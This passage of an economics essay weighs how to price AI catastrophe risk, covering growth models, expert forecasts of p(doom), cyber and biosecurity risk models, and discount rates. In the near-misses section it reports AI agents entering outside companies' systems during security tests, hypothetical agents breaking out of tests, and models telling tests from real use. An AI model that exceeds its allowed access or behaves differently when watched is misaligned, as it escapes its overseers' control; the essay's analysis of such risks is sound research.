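| 4 | 0.25% | 1% | 1.25% |

Going slightly faster reduces the risk at speed 1, so the marginal cost there is negative, but it increases the risk at speed 4. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. This means a permanent standstill is typically not the safest choice, but it doesn't show that AI is now moving too slowly. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, therefore goes too far when it treats the result as a general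 argument against slowing down.

The effect of wealth on safety also depends on government action. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's view that present policy is far from the best. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI running the economy might underestimate the risk and take no precautions, however rich the economy became, if its values were fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous.

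A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that speeding up may not be safer if the risk is low now and will peak very high, as it might with artificial general intelligence. In the simplest model, speeding up still helps if humanity is going to cross the peak anyway. But the objection is stronger if there is another option, such as waiting for better defences. With a peak of 10 percent a year in the invented example, X would be about 3 at normal speed, and as much risk would take 3,000 years to build up at a standstill. Waiting a few decades would therefore add very little risk. The participant also suggests flattening the risk curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also supports.

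Their argument is strong against slowing all technology, but they say it isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. It is a much weaker reason to expect a frontier training run to have a negative marginal cost, because such a run speeds up one dangerous technology more than the defences against it. The marginal cost could still be negative for some runs, such as one that produces a model for finding and fixing security flaws. Under a single price per operation, the charge for that run would be the same as for any other run of its size.

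### Benefits to outsiders

A training run that adds to the risk may also benefit people who don't pay for it. In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that the right tax on computing power could be negative, because chip makers learn by producing, which makes later chips cheaper for everyone. Computing is also a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, and its suppliers don't collect the full value of the inventions it makes possible. But Albrecht cautions that much of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, the leading chip maker, in which case it isn't an externality. He is also sceptical of externality arguments in general, because people can use them to assert either that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

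He also appeals to a standard result in tax theory, that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods. Taxing computing power would raise the cost of drug discovery, fraud detection and everything else that depends on it. This is a good argument against taxing it to raise revenue, but it doesn't rule out a tax that corrects a harm, such as a tax on the smoke from coal, which businesses also use to make other goods.

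Supporters of a risk charge can answer the point about spillovers by pricing the benefits and the risk separately. Suppose a weather-forecasting company and a frontier laboratory use the same amount of computing power, and each creates $100 million of benefits for outsiders, but the laboratory also creates $800 million of expected harm. Their combined net harm is $600 million, so each would pay $300 million under a single tax on computing power. With a separate subsidy and risk charge, the forecaster would receive $100 million and the laboratory would pay a net $700 million.

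EPA can combine benefits and harms in one carbon figure because every tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same mix of faster crop growth and extra heat. Two training runs of the same size can have very different mixes of benefit and harm, so a price per operation that combined the two would be wrong for most runs.

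## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Even if a regulator chose a unit of AI development, it would still need to know the slope of the hazard curve to set a price. The slope is how much the probability of catastrophe changes with a little more development or protection. Experts usually give only the overall probability, or p(doom).

### Two people who both say 5 percent

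Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 percent, and both expect developers to carry out 1,000 more frontier training runs. Ana thinks those runs will create all the danger, in equal shares. Ben thinks 99 percent of the danger comes from models and methods that already exist. With the $800 trillion loss from the earlier example, their prices differ a hundredfold:

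| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Part that depends on the 1,000 runs | 5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Risk added by each run | 50 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| Charge per run | $40 billion | $400 million |

Someone else might put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, attribute all but 0.05 percentage points of it to existing models, and arrive at the same charge as Ben. People can also disagree this much about how well safeguards work. If Ana expects a testing law to remove half the risk and Ben expects it to remove half a percent of it, her estimate of the law's value is a hundred times his.

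### What AI researchers answered

Most of the survey evidence is about the level of risk. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those they contacted took part, or 2,778 researchers. Many of them answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

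| Question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from AI by any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from losing control of AI, which is only one of those causes. Yet the median answer to the question about losing control was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers. The choice of average matters even more, since using the mean instead of the median for the first question would more than triple the expected loss.

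Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a talk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent on a question adapted from the first one in the table. Individual experts' estimates range even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says effectively zero. It also finds that many AI experts have had little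 exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

One question in the 2023 survey comes closer to measuring the slope. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. These answers reflect the hoped-for benefits of AI as well as the risks, so they don't measure the slope, but they give little reason to think researchers agree even on whether it is positive.

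### Skilled forecasters against specialists

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated long-term risks, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

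The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes months of discussion between a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The two groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much. Answering one of the most useful short-term questions they found would narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point. They were closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Part of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for a price set now.

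Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe superforecasters or specialists about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 169 participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well. More of the tournament's questions will be settled by 2030, and the results may show whether the people who forecast well over eight years also hold different views about extinction.

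### Forecasts that give a slope

Some newer studies estimate how the risk would change under stated conditions, which is much closer to what is needed to set a price. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

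The experts also estimated the yearly risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate was 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' safeguards and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

These answers are enough to calculate a rough price. If each life is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. An AI model that matched the virologists would therefore add at least $12 billion a year in expected harm, and the safeguards in the influenza scenario would remove at least $8.5 billion.

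Most participants in the forecast expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had predicted that this would raise the yearly risk to about 1.5 percent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. But the respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two groups were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasts of how much an AI capability would raise the risk may not hold once AI has that capability.

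Parry and colleagues had a better check, a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site that gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual shares were 6.6 and 5.2 percent respectively, with no statistically significant difference. For the AI group, superforecasters' forecasts were the closest, at 16 percent, and virologists' were the furthest off, at 40 percent. The samples were small, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but the ranking held in more than three quarters of the researchers' resamples of the data.

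Once the forecasters knew the results, they said how likely an outbreak would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently:

| Share of novices who succeed with AI | Median yearly chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is a hazard curve, and researchers can measure the left-hand column. Each extra percentage point of novices who succeed adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk, an expected loss of roughly $200 million a year if an outbreak kills 100,000 people. The right-hand column is still forecasters' opinion. In the first round, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, but people who see the same numbers may converge without becoming more accurate.

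The best evidence on catastrophes of the scale considered here comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

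| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By 2100 the gap is 8 percentage points. A catastrophe of this kind would kill at least 800 million people, a loss of $8 quadrillion, so 8 points add $640 trillion to the expected loss. To turn that into a charge, an analyst would have to divide it among whatever makes progress rapid. If that is 1,000 extra training runs, the charge would be $640 billion per run, and if it is 100,000, the charge would be $6.4 billion. The forecasts don't show which number to use. They also don't show that slowing progress would lower the risk by 8 points, because a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as more intense competition between countries.

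Combining the two columns into one overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the panel's published results don't include. After criticism on a forum page about the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute clarified that an earlier result meant the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel's members to say that AI in 2030 most resembled a rapid scenario. This forecast of colleagues' opinions could differ a lot from the probability of rapid progress.

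### Building the estimate from steps

Researchers can also break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each model,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

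Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the loss rises to about $101 million, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who estimates every factor at twice its true value gets a loss 16 times too high.

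Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attacks made without AI, using case studies and reports on real attacks. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete a given task on a standard hacking test. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in two rounds with a discussion between them. That scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other scenarios.

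In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss. For the ransomware scenario, however, the human experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to lower the loss, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify where they disagree.

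Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. It is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for published weights. A charge could use such a multiplier directly, but they chose its values themselves for illustration. Even their starting point, the world's losses from cybercrime without AI, is uncertain. They use $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. When they applied the same method to biological attacks, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

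One approach to estimating the probability of a catastrophe comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents into sequences of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this method fits AI poorly because it assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system used in unpredictable settings.

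The steps may also be connected. If an attack needs two steps and each has a 10 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds 1 percent of the time if the steps are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five quantities has 10 pairs to check for such connections, and one with ten has 45.

The risk models are weakest for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing that risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the abilities and tendencies of today's AI models would develop into a loss-of-control risk. An official figure based only on the better risk models would therefore price cyberattacks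 but omit loss of control, which worries many researchers most.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any existing estimate of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability. They consider three ways of doing so.

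Inductive estimates use past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable group for extinction by AI. The industrial revolution and past animal extinctions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

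It is hard to dispute that there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, but some of the steps that could lead to one do have past cases. For example, the Active Site trial measured how much AI helped novices in a laboratory, and the result surprised most forecasters. Such evidence can improve estimates of the risk from misuse. It helps much less with loss of control, because nobody knows what steps would lead to it.

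Deductive estimates derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should happen and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. The inputs to Gan's hazard formula are judgements, although the formula resembles such a theory. Nuclear regulators also use expert judgement to estimate risks, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out, but their experts understand the parts and physics of the machines they are judging.

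The remaining method is subjective estimation, in which a forecaster gives a number and asks people to trust it because of past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1 percent. If the questions cover events of every likelihood, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

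Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. Researchers could detect this kind of exaggeration with a few hundred well-chosen questions if all of them were about rare events. If 300 unrelated events each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 percent chance expects three to happen, and if that forecaster were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point still holds, because someone who is good at judging rare floods or bank failures may be bad at judging AI.

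They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because they give an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reply is a good one, because the claim that restrictions raise the risk needs evidence just as the claim that they lower it does.

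The philosophical dispute matters less for setting a price than it first seems. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute took part in a 2026 panel on using forecasts in policy. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) presents the general case for forecasts, that people who must act under uncertainty do better if they state likelihoods and revise them as information arrives. An agency could follow that advice when deciding whether to fund a safety programme and still lack grounds for a tax rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against charging developers on the basis of a probability that nobody can check.

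### What near misses can teach

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that AI agents had entered outside companies' real computer systems during security tests. None was a catastrophe, but safety engineers in other industries learn a great deal from less severe events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that sectors such as nuclear power use clear criteria to define reportable incidents, including near misses.

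Nuclear engineers can use near misses to estimate the rate of accidents that haven't happened. Suppose a reactor loses its main power supply and has two independent backups, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The chance of damage to the core is then 1 in 10,000. If reactors have ten such events in 1,000 combined years of operation, the estimated rate of core damage from these events is one in a million per reactor per year.

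If AI agents break out of their tests ten times in a year, an analyst repeating the calculation needs the chance that one such incident leads to a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100, and if it is 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk is 1 in a million. Engineers know which of the reactor's backups remain and how often each one fails, but nobody has a list of what would keep an AI break-in at one company from leading to the deaths of millions of people.

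Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests developers ran and how closely they watched. Ten break-outs in 1,000 tests are much more worrying than ten in 10 million. Jackson and colleagues add that incident records often omit which AI tools were involved, and that it can be hard to tell how much an AI system contributed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of such incidents as still at an early stage.

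The same data could be quite informative about a single safeguard. If agents escape in 5 of 1,000 tests with one method of isolation and in 1 of 1,000 with another, the second method reduces escapes by about 80 percent under test conditions. This measures the effect of only one safeguard, and the effect may not hold outside the tests, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models could distinguish testing from real use.

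### A fair comparison with climate

Climate economists also rely on judgement to estimate how likely catastrophes are. Hope's PAGE model, for example, used expert opinion to set the probability of a discontinuity, because nobody has a record of Greenland's ice sheet melting under modern conditions. Someone who rejects every AI estimate because it rests on expert opinion should also reject these parts of the climate models.

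But those parts make up a limited share of the carbon figure. In the study EPA cites, adding eight tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about a quarter, which would add about $48 to $190. If the true addition were between a tenth of that and ten times that, the total would be between about $195 and $665 a tonne. For an AI catastrophe, the same tenfold uncertainty in either direction applies to the entire price, so the earlier charge of $0.80 per 10^18 operations could be anything from $0.08 to $8.

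Climate researchers also have a clearer baseline because, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, they can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI companies work to make their models controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A 5 percent estimate of the probability of catastrophe therefore includes a guess about future safety work, and two people may guess differently without noticing.

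Data do exist for some of AI's ordinary damages. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Researchers can eventually compare at least one of these forecasts with the actual total. They could also study differences between industries or countries that adopt AI at different speeds, much as climate economists compare hot and cool years. The two forecasts differ by $24 billion a year. The panel's 8-point gap in catastrophe risk, spread evenly over 75 years, is worth about $8.5 trillion a year, more than 300 times as much, and no comparable data exist for it.

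## Discounting and the weight given to future people

Two analysts who agree on the probability of a catastrophe in 2100 can put very different prices on it today if one discounts the future more heavily. Climate economists have argued about the right rate for decades, and US agencies have changed the official one several times. Much of that argument applies to AI, but AI might also change how fast the economy grows and whether anyone is alive in 2100, and both affect the discount rate.

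### The Ramsey rule

EPA's 2023 carbon figure uses a formula based on work that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the yearly discount rate. The first term, ρ, is impatience, which economists call the pure rate of time preference. It is how much less people value the same wellbeing for each year they have to wait for it. If ρ is zero, a happy day in 2126 counts as much as a happy day now.

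The second term is a reason for even a perfectly patient person to discount the future. Here g is yearly growth in consumption per person, and η is the coefficient of risk aversion from Jones's models. If η is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. People who expect their grandchildren to be richer can therefore count a dollar of damage to those grandchildren as less serious than one today.

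In its central case, EPA sets ρ at 0.20 percent and η at 1.24. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, the discount rate is 0.20 + 1.24 × 1.5, or about 2.1 percent, nearly all of it due to growth. If consumption shrank by 1 percent a year, the rate would be about minus 1 percent, and future damage would count for more than the same damage today. A few of EPA's simulated futures include years like that.

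### Ethics or markets

Economists disagree about how to set ρ and η. Some take a prescriptive approach and choose them on ethical grounds. Ramsey did this, and called it "ethically indefensible" to give less weight to later generations' wellbeing. Others take a descriptive approach and infer the rate from what people do with their money, arguing that officials should not replace the public's preferences with their own.

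The best-known clash between the two approaches followed the Stern review. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives Stern's preferred discount rate as 1.4 percent and quotes Nordhaus calling this "an extreme assumption about discounting". Dasgupta (2006) compared Stern's and Nordhaus's assumptions and found that the main ethical difference was in ρ. Stern used 0.1 percent, while Nordhaus started at 3 percent and let it fall to about 1 percent over 300 years. Both set η at 1.

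With growth of 1.3 percent a year, Stern's assumptions give a discount rate of 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's starting values give 4.3 percent. If those rates stay constant, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $15 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus (2006) concluded that Stern's case for immediate, drastic cuts in emissions would not hold with discount rates consistent with the market.

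The market argument is partly about compensation. At a 4.3 percent return, $15 invested today will grow to $1,000 in a century. Spending $249 now to prevent $1,000 of damage in a century therefore looks wasteful, because investing the same money could leave our descendants far more. But as EPA points out, nothing guarantees that anyone will invest the $15.

Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's rate has absurd consequences. In an example quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. At Stern's rate, people today should be willing to pay 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. A rough calculation gives 8 percent, which is still large. With η at 1, growth increases the yearly loss at the same rate as it reduces the value of each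 dollar, so only Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent discounts the losses. With ρ fixed at 3 percent, removing the wrinkle would be worth only about $500 million.

Another objection is that Stern's values for ρ and η imply that people should save far more than anyone does. In a simple economy where all income comes from investments earning a steady 4 percent, they should save 97.5 percent of their income for later generations. Raising η to 2 lowers the share to 49 percent, so someone can keep Stern's ρ and avoid the worst of the problem by assuming that extra wealth loses value faster as people get richer.

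The market-based approach is also limited by the lack of a market in safe assets that pay out in 200 years. Interest rates reflect how people trade money over ten or thirty years, mostly within their own lifetimes. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but stressed how unsure economists are about which rate to use for climate change. That uncertainty favours lower rates for the distant future.

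### The official US rates

In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent for ordinary regulations. The lower rate was roughly what ten-year government bonds had earned after inflation over the previous thirty years, and the higher one was an estimate of the return on private investment. At 7 percent, $1,000 of damage a century away is worth $1.15 today.

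The interagency group that set the social cost of carbon in 2010 used discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. It took the 3 percent rate from the Office of Management and Budget. The 5 percent rate allowed for the possibility that climate damage would be worst when the economy was doing well and people could best afford it. The 2.5 percent rate allowed for uncertainty about future interest rates, and was also a concession to people who objected to 3 percent on ethical grounds. From 2017 to 2020, agencies went back to 3 and 7 percent.

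EPA's 2023 report also takes the descriptive approach, but with newer data. Ten-year government bonds earned an average of 1.6 to 2.0 percent after inflation from 1991 to 2020, depending on how analysts measure expected inflation. From 1973 to 2020 they earned 2.1 to 2.8 percent. In each of three surveys of economists, the median answer for the right social discount rate was 2 percent. EPA therefore used 2 percent as its central near-term rate, with 1.5 and 2.5 percent as alternatives, and chose values of ρ and η to match each one. The last column gives the resulting carbon figures, taken from Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

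| Near-term rate | ρ | η | Cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $120 |
| 2% | 0.20% | 1.24 | $190 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $340 |

One percentage point nearly triples the figure, a far bigger effect than switching damage functions has.

Fraas and colleagues think EPA's rates are too low and recommend returning to 3 and 5 percent for now. They argue that the Federal Reserve held bond returns down artificially after 2007, and that bond returns are a poor guide to how ordinary households discount the future. More than 99 percent of families in the bottom 60 percent by income own no bonds directly. Researchers who infer discount rates from people's choices often get much higher numbers, such as an average of 13 percent for used-car buyers.

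The point about the Federal Reserve is fair, since EPA's case for a 2 percent discount rate depends on interest rates staying low. The evidence from used cars is less persuasive. Many buyers are short of cash or can borrow only at high rates, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they care what happens to their grandchildren. At 13 percent, a dollar of damage a century from now would be worth about a two-thousandth of a cent today.

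### Why the effective rate falls

EPA's 2 percent discount rate applies only to roughly the first decade. After that, the effective rate declines because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. The table shows what $1,000 of future damage is worth today if the right rate is constant and equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent.

| Years ahead | At 1% | At 5% | Average of the two | Single rate that gives this average |
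|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $614 | $760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $370 | $8 | $189 | 1.7% |
| 300 | $51 | Less than 1 cent | $25 | 1.2% |

The average of 1 and 5 percent is 3 percent, but the single rate in the last column is always lower and gets closer to 1 percent over longer periods. At 300 years, the 5 percent case adds almost nothing to the average discount factor, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1 percent case.

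EPA derives its falling discount rates from simulated economic growth rather than a preset schedule. Each of its 10,000 simulated futures has its own growth path, which the Ramsey rule converts into a discount rate for that future. Slow growth tends to persist, so some futures stay poor for a long time, and damage in those futures gets more weight. EPA chose ρ and η so that the resulting decline in rates matches what economists have estimated from historical interest rates.

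This is also how EPA allows for risk aversion. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one in which people are twice as rich as today and one in which they are no richer. With η at 1.24 and impatience left out, a dollar of damage counts as 42 cents in the richer future and as a full dollar in the poorer one. If climate change does $150 of damage in the richer future and $50 in the poorer one, the expected harm is valued at $57. If the amounts are reversed, it is valued at $86. The average damage is $100 in both cases, but people would pay more to avoid damage that comes when they are poorer.

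The earlier official estimates accounted for risk crudely, by adding a lower and a higher discount rate and a fourth figure for an unusually bad outcome. EPA's method is better, but it uses a single parameter, η, to represent both how people trade present against future consumption and how strongly they avoid risk. Values of 1 to 1.5 fit the evidence on the first, while some economists think it takes values between 2 and 10 to explain the second. Raising η would not solve this, because in a growing economy it would also raise the discount rate. Newer formulas use a separate parameter for each, but EPA judged that economists don't yet agree on how to use them. It concedes that its figure probably undervalues the reduction in risk from cutting emissions.

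### A loss in ten years and a loss in a hundred

The training run in the earlier example created an expected loss of $800 million. If the danger comes later, the price depends on the discount rate as follows:

| Years until the danger comes | Value today at 5% | Value today at 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $491 million | $656 million | 1.3 |
| 30 | $185 million | $442 million | 2.4 |
| 100 | $6 million | $110 million | 18 |

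Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years and counts only people now alive can ignore most of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discount rates. Lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 2 percent raises the price of the risk by about a third, while the estimated probability of catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of thousands. This low sensitivity to the discount rate is an advantage over the social cost of carbon, where much of the harm comes after 2070.

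The advantage disappears once the count includes people who would have lived in later centuries, since their losses are as distant as any in climate economics. The Australian Treasury lecture shows that at an ordinary discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. Even at 2 percent, one life now would be worth about 20,000 lives five centuries from now.

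The market argument for a high discount rate is also weaker here. It assumes that people could compensate their descendants by investing money today. That could work for a flooded city, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

### If AI makes everyone much richer

Jones and other economists consider the possibility that AI will raise growth to 10 percent a year. If consumption per person grew that fast, EPA's central values would give a discount rate of

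0.20 + 1.24 × 10 = 12.6 percent

The other two sets of values in EPA's report give discount rates of 10.2 and 14.7 percent. At 12.6 percent, $1,000 of damage 30 years from now is worth $28 today. For damaged property this makes sense, because people would be 17 times richer by then and could easily pay for repairs.

Discounting heavily for growth makes much less sense for deaths, because EPA assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. With 10 percent growth, a life worth $10 million today would be worth about $174 million in 30 years. Discounting that at 12.6 percent gives about $5 million. With 1.5 percent growth, the same calculation gives $8.5 million. The growth boom therefore reduces the price of a future death by less than half. An analyst who used the 12.6 percent rate but forgot to raise the value of life would get $284,000.

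Jones avoids the problem in his model of safety spending by discounting wellbeing instead of money. His rate of 1 percent a year corresponds to ρ and doesn't depend on growth. This method is cleaner for a catastrophe in which most of the loss is human lives.

Losses that are actually in dollars, such as wrecked power grids, still need a discount rate, and nobody knows whether the boom will come. If growth is equally likely to be 1.5 or 10 percent, the effective discount rate over 30 years is about 4.3 percent, below the 7.3 percent average of the two discount rates, for the reason given above. But this assumes the damage is equally likely in both cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a catastrophe much more likely if AI progress is rapid. If rapid progress also brings rapid growth, most of the expected damage comes in the high-growth case, where the discount rate is also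 high, and 4.3 percent is too low.

### When the rate contains the risk

Stern thought people's impatience should not count, and set ρ at 0.1 percent only to account for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefits of climate policy. According to EPA, his rate corresponds to a 91 percent chance that humanity survives the next 100 years.

Stern's discount rate includes a chance of human extinction from events such as asteroids and nuclear war. This is reasonable for carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide barely changes the chance of either. For AI, however, the analyst is trying to price the chance of extinction itself. Anyone who borrowed Stern's rate would already be assuming a 9 percent risk of extinction per century, which is higher than the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years.

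A model can count extinction risk twice if it includes the risk in both its survival probabilities and its discount rate. Suppose AI creates a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, and a model already multiplies any benefit 50 years from now by 61 percent, the chance that people are still around to receive it. If the discount rate also includes that 1 percent, the model cuts the benefit to 37 percent of its original value. The formula in the Australian Treasury lecture avoids this by multiplying each year's wellbeing by a separate survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. An analyst can then compare survival with and without the extra AI development, and include only the other reasons for discounting in the rate.

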